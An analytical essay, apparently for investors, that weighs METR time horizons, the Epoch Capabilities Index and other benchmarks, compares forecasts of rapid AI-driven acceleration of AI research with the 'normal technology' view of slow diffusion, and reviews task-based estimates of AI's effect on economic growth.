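Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed that easier range long ago and have not slowed down, which makes their recent gains more impressive.

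The idea of a month-long task is questionable. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, points out in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that people usually split a month of work into smaller tasks. If AI agents could divide the work themselves and handle 80-hour pieces, they might make progress on projects of any size, and their time horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

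### What half the time is worth

Suppose a task takes $1,000 of an employee's time. An agent that succeeds half the time saves $500 on average, so it is worth using only if running it and checking its work cost less than $500. Programming tasks with automatic tests often meet that condition. A legal brief may take nearly as long to check as to write, and an unnoticed mistake can cost far more than the agent saves.

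Horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes.

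METR accepts that its 80% figures are rough. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would up to double recent models' 80% horizons and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If METR is right and Ord's model holds, the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, or 22 months at the current pace.

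The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can use it for those straight away.

### Work without an answer key

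Ord noted that a program could grade every task in METR's original set. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the Capabilities Index, found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

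Figures from inside the labs suggest a large gap between how agents perform on METR's tasks and on the labs' own research. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete roughly 85% of three-hour tasks in METR's set if its success rate fell with task length the way GPT-5's does. Results also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents do well on those checks but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

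Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap between METR's chart and real work using data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, he put the horizon on real internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' Epoch scores, and because some of the tasks that staff delegated may have been impossible for anyone. Even a tenfold gap would put real work about a year behind the chart at the current pace.

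More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. A constant gap only delays the date when AI can do a given job, whereas a widening gap means that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work. Four months of data from one company can't establish that, but it is the result most worth checking again.

METR agrees with much of this criticism. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real labour, and says a two-hour task is comparable to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

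The November update added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use, but its staff accepted none of the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best model nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a trend.

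In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models realistic tasks based on Epoch's own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models scored 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that newer models, including the two that now lead Epoch's index, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

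### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), gave agents the same briefs and files as the freelancers. Evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at about 21%.

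This is the most relevant of the three measures to revenue, because each success is work that somebody once paid for. It also addresses part of the objection about checkable tasks, because people judge the results. But it leaves out finding clients, clarifying what they want and making revisions, and freelance projects are a small part of the economy. It also doesn't show what an AI company could charge, because if several models can do a project, its price may fall far below what the freelancer earned.

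In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis built a test around what customers might pay for. They chose 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance, and left out government and real estate. They think many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A smarter model brings in no extra revenue from those tasks unless it is also cheaper.

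Puzzle and mathematics scores are only loosely and indirectly linked to revenue, though they can reveal skills that later appear in products. Models can also improve rapidly at tasks that no business needs done. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

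### Worn-out tests and the Epoch index

A test stops being useful for measuring progress once the best models pass nearly all of it. METR's older set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

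Replacing such tests is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in METR's November set are estimates, so the 27-hour figure is based on weaker measurements than the early part of the chart.

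Test questions also leak into training data. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Many of the grading tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. METR limits leaks by keeping about 85% of its tasks private. Epoch reviews other groups' tests. Of the eight it reviewed in one batch in October, it verified one, judged three flawed and found too little information to judge the other four.

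The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with wear by combining many tests. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), model the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

$$\text{score}_{mb}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old test wears out.

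This scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. The 24-point rise over 15 months works out to about 19 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Small differences between models' overall scores mean little, because published scores for the same model can differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a score of 166, but Epoch's figure in November was 169. That three-point gap equals more than two months of progress at the trend rate. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software.

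The larger weakness is that a point has no meaning outside the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If so, a gain of "19 points a year" is evidence that models are improving, but it can't show whether their usefulness is growing faster over time. Time horizons avoid this problem because they are measured in hours, but they mainly cover software.

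### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have predicted both faster and slower AI progress than occurred. The table includes two forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the later forecast.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
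| Seven-month doubling (Kwa and colleagues, March 2025), which implies a 7-hour horizon by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too slow |
| An 8-hour horizon possible by August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
| 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 (*AI 2027*) | About 75% | Too fast |
| A 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, probably 15 to 40 (Planned Obsolescence, January 2026) | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |
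| Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 (Planned Obsolescence, a month later) | Up to 27 hours in November | Too fast so far |
| Under 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues, August 2026) | About 1.7-fold | Too slow |

Cotra's two forecasts show how easily one result can mislead. She quadrupled her estimate after Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours, despite the very wide confidence interval, and her original forecast now looks better than the revised one. But METR has changed its tasks since then, and she had warned that it might struggle to measure such long horizons.

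The last outcome in the table is the least certain. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for the cause. The AI Futures Project still moved its forecasts earlier because of the estimate.

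Companies' own targets are harder to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received. Both statements can be true, because "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the agents succeed.

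The three wrong forecasts of time horizons were each off by a factor of 3.5 to 3.8, or just under two doublings, which is 7 to 13 months of progress depending on the doubling time. An error of that size is tolerable in a valuation. In the earlier example of a company that loses money for three years before turning a profit, one more year of losses cuts its value from $125 billion to about $105 billion. The delay could be much longer if AI keeps improving more slowly at paid work than at METR's tasks.

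## Weighing the case for a breakthrough against the case for gradual change

People can agree on every measurement of AI's progress so far and still expect very different things by 2030. They disagree mainly about whether AI will soon speed up its own development and how quickly people and organisations will learn to use it.

### The breakthrough argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities will keep rising at least as fast as they have recently.
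2. AI will take over most AI research, which consists largely of programming and running experiments on computers.
3. Automated research will speed up progress, and the better AI that results will speed it up again.
4. Within a few years, AI will therefore be able to do most cognitive work.

Without the third premise, the argument only extends current trends. Those trends also lead to very capable AI, but over a longer and less certain period.

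The best-known version of the case for a breakthrough is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The scenario was never a consensus forecast. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the group began writing, co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo later said that by publication the authors already expected slower progress.

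Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The next month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group had raised that figure to between 70% and 90%.

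The group's main milestone was an "automated coder", the point at which a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland gave a median of January 2030, Kokotajlo November 2027 and Halstead January 2029 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

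In November Lifland and colleagues announced much shorter timelines for a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", which they now think will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's timeline shortened by at least two years in under three months.

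The main cause of the shift was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The group supported its forecast with several extrapolations, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all the methods rely on about a year of data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so an investor who expects regulation or a voluntary pause should use later dates.

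Lab leaders' timelines are nearly as short. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Sam Altman's internal goal at OpenAI is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he has said the company may miss it.

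These people have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also run companies whose valuations depend on such forecasts. One of the labs' forecasts can be checked very soon. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why that was unlikely. Anthropic's best public model still falls short of the standard Epoch applies to its own office staff, so the prediction will probably fail unless unreleased models are far better.

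### Whether faster research feeds on itself

AI research improves models partly by using computing power more efficiently. Researchers track this with "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the extra computing power that older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. If a lab doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

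Better algorithms come from research, which needs both people (or AI agents) to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research output:

$$R=L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times the labour with the same computing power produces only about 3.5 times the research, because more ideas have to wait to be tested.

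Good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies research labour by $a$, because the AI researchers improve, and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by $d$. With experimental computing power fixed, progress accelerates only if

$$a^{0.55}>d.$$

If labour doubles each time, research output rises by 46%. The next doubling then takes about 11% less time than the last if it needs 30% more research, but 16% more time if it needs 70% more. Premise 3 is true in the first case and false in the second, even though AI does a growing share of the work in both.

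The formula may overstate the case for a breakthrough, since it assumes more labour can always partly make up for scarce computing power. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, extra AI researchers add nothing. More computing power would loosen the condition, but a lab has to pay for it and wait for someone to build it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to see how much faster research labour must have become:

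1. Overall progress has doubled in speed. Growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace now takes perhaps a tenfold increase.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Measured speed-ups for programmers vary widely. METR's experiment with outside developers found speed-ups of only 4% to 20%, but METR (2026) warned in February that these were probably too low because a growing number of developers refused to work without AI.

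At the other extreme, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined what the eightfold increase implies for research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double their useful output. So either AI has sped up the rest of the work too, or much of the extra code adds little.

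METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it made its estimate. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important part of the argument.

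Even the public part of the estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other labs' models. Another limitation is that most of the benchmarks have clear answers.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He calculates that counting this extra power reduces AI's share from about 80% to under half. With overall progress at twice its old speed, AI alone would account for a speed-up of less than 1.5-fold, instead of 1.8-fold. If he is right, the feedback depends on buying more chips at every step, so the pace of data centre construction would limit it before long.

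AI is very probably speeding up AI research, but after one year a one-off gain from better tools would look much the same as a loop that keeps accelerating. To tell them apart, forecasters need to know whether the speed-up is still growing, and so far they have only rough guesses of its size in the spring.

### Why capable AI may spread slowly

The standard case for gradual change comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect people to keep control of it and absorb it into the economy as they did electricity and the internet. They count those technologies as normal too, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small.

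They separate the invention of AI methods from the creation of products and the spread of those products through the economy. In Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, he splits the last stage into early adoption and adaptation. His examples come from software:

| Stage | Example | Main limits on its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Computing power, experiments, harder ideas |
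| Application in products | An AI code editor | Reliability, safety, fit with real tasks |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Skills, trust, cost |
| Adaptation, or full diffusion | Extreme personalisation of software | Organisational change, law, tacit knowledge |

Higher test scores directly speed up only the first stage. A model that answers 95% of medical questions correctly could still be unsafe as a product if nobody can tell which 5% of its answers are wrong. A software company can release an app and fix its faults later, but a hospital has to find the dangerous faults before using the product. That takes trials on real patients, which faster computers do little to shorten.

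Organisations also delay adoption. Nobody has written down much of what employees know, such as which supplier is always late or which figures in a database are wrong, so an AI model can't learn it from the internet. A company also has to decide who checks the AI's work and who is to blame for its mistakes, and in medicine, law and finance regulators may have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits put adoption in high-stakes fields decades behind what the technology can do.

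Advocates of a breakthrough can reply that these limits assume AI is a tool that people must learn to use. A sufficiently capable AI agent could read a company's files, ask its staff questions and learn the job as a new employee does. New companies could also design their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This reply is good on tacit knowledge and organisational change, but weaker on safety trials and legal liability, which new companies also face.

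Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that anyone who came to agree with them for that reason might not have understood the thesis. A single product is weak evidence of how a technology spreads through an economy.

By the same logic, an impressive model doesn't refute "AI as Normal Technology", so its view is harder to test than the AI Futures Project's, which includes dates and probabilities. The paper's predictions are intended to show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they have no probabilities attached.

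### Proofs, code and slow-moving firms

The most striking evidence for rapid invention comes from mathematics in 2026. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results make it hard to argue that change will be gradual because AI can't produce original ideas.

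But mathematics has almost none of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A computer can check a proof, no patient suffers if an attempt fails, and nobody has to reorganise a department to use the result. These proofs are therefore strong evidence about invention but little evidence about diffusion. They are also imperfect evidence for premise 2, because AI researchers often need expensive experiments to learn whether an idea works.

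Even within software, AI performs much better on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks and two or three times shorter on typical internal work at AI companies, a 40- to 60-fold gap between the two. Redwood saw no sign that the gap between METR's tasks and internal work was growing quickly, but Naam's later figures from OpenAI suggest that it is.

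AI-written code is a bigger problem for the gradual view than the proofs are, because adoption was fast too. In about two years, Anthropic's engineers went from copying Claude's suggestions to mostly directing and reviewing its work. They are unusually skilled and willing users, but the company's revenue comes from outside customers, and its run rate has reached $81 billion after revenue of under $5 billion in 2025. Spending on that scale doesn't fit the view that every industry will take decades to adopt AI, but it is consistent with software going first because programmers can test the results and undo mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate is still only about 0.1% of world output.

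Evidence that most firms are changing slowly does little to weaken the first three premises of the breakthrough argument, because a lab can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. Labs could build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while insurers were still testing chatbots. The evidence does cast doubt on the step from premise 4 to profit, because AI companies earn nothing from customers who haven't adopted their products.

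A calculation by the AI Futures Project shows how much depends on that step. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that pattern continued, Anthropic would reach the $920 billion in revenue its listing price requires after a gain of 16 points, or about one more year of progress, and its shares would be extremely cheap.

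The group doesn't expect the pattern to hold, since revenue also depends on margins and on how much computing power a lab devotes to customers. Its median estimate in August was that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is slightly below even that range.

### What a wider panel of forecasters expects

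Most participants in this debate have publicly taken a side. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys a broader group every month, made up of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so the panel isn't limited to AI developers.

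The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May that year. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

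| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but the results still point to a much later arrival than the AI Futures Project expects. Its members see a 35% to 65% chance of an even more capable system before 2028.

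Superforecasters now largely agree with the experts. Both groups also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Among people who had also answered the question in 2025, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06. Lab leaders are much more optimistic than either group.

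The panel has already underestimated the pace of progress on one question. While the survey was still running, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what both groups expected for the end of the year. The best 50% horizon has since reached 27 hours, on a new set of tasks. If the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a third of that, it is now five to nine hours, so the milestone that experts expected in 2030 has either arrived or is probably months away.

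That is a reason to move the panel's dates for AGI earlier, particularly since its members answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the autumn's proofs. But it doesn't justify adopting the AI Futures Project's dates, because LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk job, while the time horizon mostly covers software.

In a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave an average 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be at least moderate, a level that included AI that can run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete five-day coding tasks. AI experts gave 62%. Yet the economists forecast growth close to past trends, so their caution comes mostly from doubts about how quickly AI will change the economy.

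### Where the two views differ in 2027 and 2028

Neither side has committed to a full set of tests, but their arguments imply different results on several things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| What to watch | If the breakthrough view is right | If the gradual-change view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at leading labs | The speed-up grows well beyond twofold during 2027 | It levels off or fades as ideas get harder and experiments wait for chips |
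| Who does AI research | By the end of 2027 a lab could replace its human researchers with AI | People still choose the experiments and judge the results in 2028 |
| Real tasks that labs give their agents | Agents finish most tasks that take a person several days | Agents keep improving on tests but remain unreliable on such work |
| Anthropic's run rate in October 2027 | About $400 billion to $570 billion, at five- to sevenfold growth | Much closer to the $103 billion on the path its listing price requires |
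| Medicine, law and finance | Organisations begin to let AI make important decisions alone by 2028 | A person still approves nearly all of them |

The second and third rows may be the hardest to check, because the labs hold the evidence. Anthropic has begun to publish some of it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures.

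The first three rows could also favour a breakthrough while the last two favour gradual change. Labs would then have extraordinary AI but too few customers ready to use it, and they would still be paying for the computing power to build the next model. For shareholders who bought into Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation, that could be worse than slower technical progress with steady adoption.

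## Translating capabilities into economic growth

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it saves them money or helps them produce more, so AI companies' revenue depends on how much output rises as models improve. Some economists estimate this increase by adding up the savings on individual tasks. Others model a whole economy in which AI also changes investment and research. Their results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year or more.

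### Adding up savings task by task

The task-by-task method relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It concerns total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly the percentage saved on those tasks multiplied by their share of the economy's costs. If trucking makes up 2% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the gain is 0.2%, because the drivers and fuel it no longer needs can produce something else. For AI, economists usually write the gain as a product:

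$$\text{gain}\approx\text{share of tasks affected}\times\text{saving per task}\times\text{weight of those costs}$$

AI mainly saves labour, so the weight is labour's share of what the tasks cost.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and make them 14.4% cheaper, a figure that already includes the weight:

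$$0.046\times0.144\approx0.66\%$$

Spread over a decade, that is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used the same framework and got a gain thirty times as large:

$$0.199\times1.751\times0.57\approx19.9\%$$

Splitting Acemoglu's two numbers into their parts shows where the difference comes from.

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali | Merali's figure relative to Acemoglu's |
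|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% | Same |
| Share of those that companies will find worth automating | 23% | 100% | 4.3 times |
| Productivity gain on each task | 27% | 175.1% | 6.5 times |
| Labour's share of the cost | About 53% | 57% | 1.07 times |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 19.9% | 30 times |

The productivity gain per task matters most. Acemoglu took his figure of 27% from early studies of call-centre work and writing tasks, in which participants used models far weaker than today's. His estimate is now useful mainly for showing what a careful economist could justify in 2024.

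Merali's higher figure comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did tasks from their profession, which took about 26 minutes on average, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished faster. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. Merali extended that trend for five years, to the middle of the decade, and used the result as the average for all ten:

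$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5}-1\approx175.1\%$$

Hulten's theorem calls for a cost saving, but 175.1% is a productivity gain. A worker who is 175.1% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, which makes the labour in each task 64% cheaper. Using 64%, the gain over the decade is 7.2%, or about 0.7% a year. Even if AI did the labour in all those tasks for free, the saving would be only 11.3% of the economy's costs (19.9% × 57%). The gain reaches 20% only if the extra work is worth as much as the original work. That is unlikely, since a company that can produce 2.75 times as many market reports probably doesn't need them all.

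Merali also assumes that companies will use AI wherever it can help, because running a model costs little compared with a professional's wages. That comparison leaves out the cost of checking the model's work and reorganising the company to use it.

Other features of the calculation make its estimate too low. The 19.9% comes from ratings of what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do. If AI could affect half of all tasks, the corrected gain would be 18% instead of 7.2%. Participants also had only a chat window, without the tools that let current agents work independently. Their gain on tasks with many steps in other software was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agents have since become much better at such work.

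Most other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and Merali's. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a total gain of 1.5% by 2035, while the OECD expects labour productivity to grow 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points faster each year in the countries most exposed to AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two higher forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs expected 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8.

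Forecasters often describe different technologies. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that low estimates consider only models like GPT-4, while the highest assume artificial general intelligence and AI that improves itself. A low estimate based on GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence against a valuation that depends on the models of 2030.

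### New work, faster invention and bottlenecks

An estimate that adds up savings covers only tasks that people already do. It leaves out the value of work that AI could do but that nobody does today because it would cost too much, such as a full legal review of every lease a tenant signs.

It also leaves out invention. If AI helps scientists find better batteries or drugs, output can keep rising long after companies have automated the original tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this omission is the biggest flaw in Acemoglu's paper, which dismisses the subject in one sentence. According to the critique, productivity growth could double even if AI only let researchers in more fields make advances by using more computing power.

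Bottlenecks work in the other direction. Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, but when some tasks become vastly cheaper, the remaining ones increasingly limit output. Suppose an insurer spends ten hours of staff time on each claim, eight on documents and two on inspecting the damage. If AI makes the document work ten times as fast, a claim takes 2.8 hours and the same staff can handle 3.6 times as many. Even if AI does the documents instantly, a claim still takes two hours, so the staff can handle at most five times as many as before.

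In general, if AI instantly does a share $a$ of the work and people have to do the rest, output can rise at most to

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times its original level. At 50% automation the limit is 2 times, at 80% it is 5, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100.

This formula partly supports both sides. If AI went from doing none of the economy's work to doing 20% of it in ten years, the limit would rise by 25%, or 2.3% a year. If it went from 60% to 80% over another ten, the limit would double, which is 7.2% a year. The same amount of automation produces much more growth when little human work remains. Slow growth early on therefore doesn't rule out fast growth later, but investors might have to wait a long time for it.

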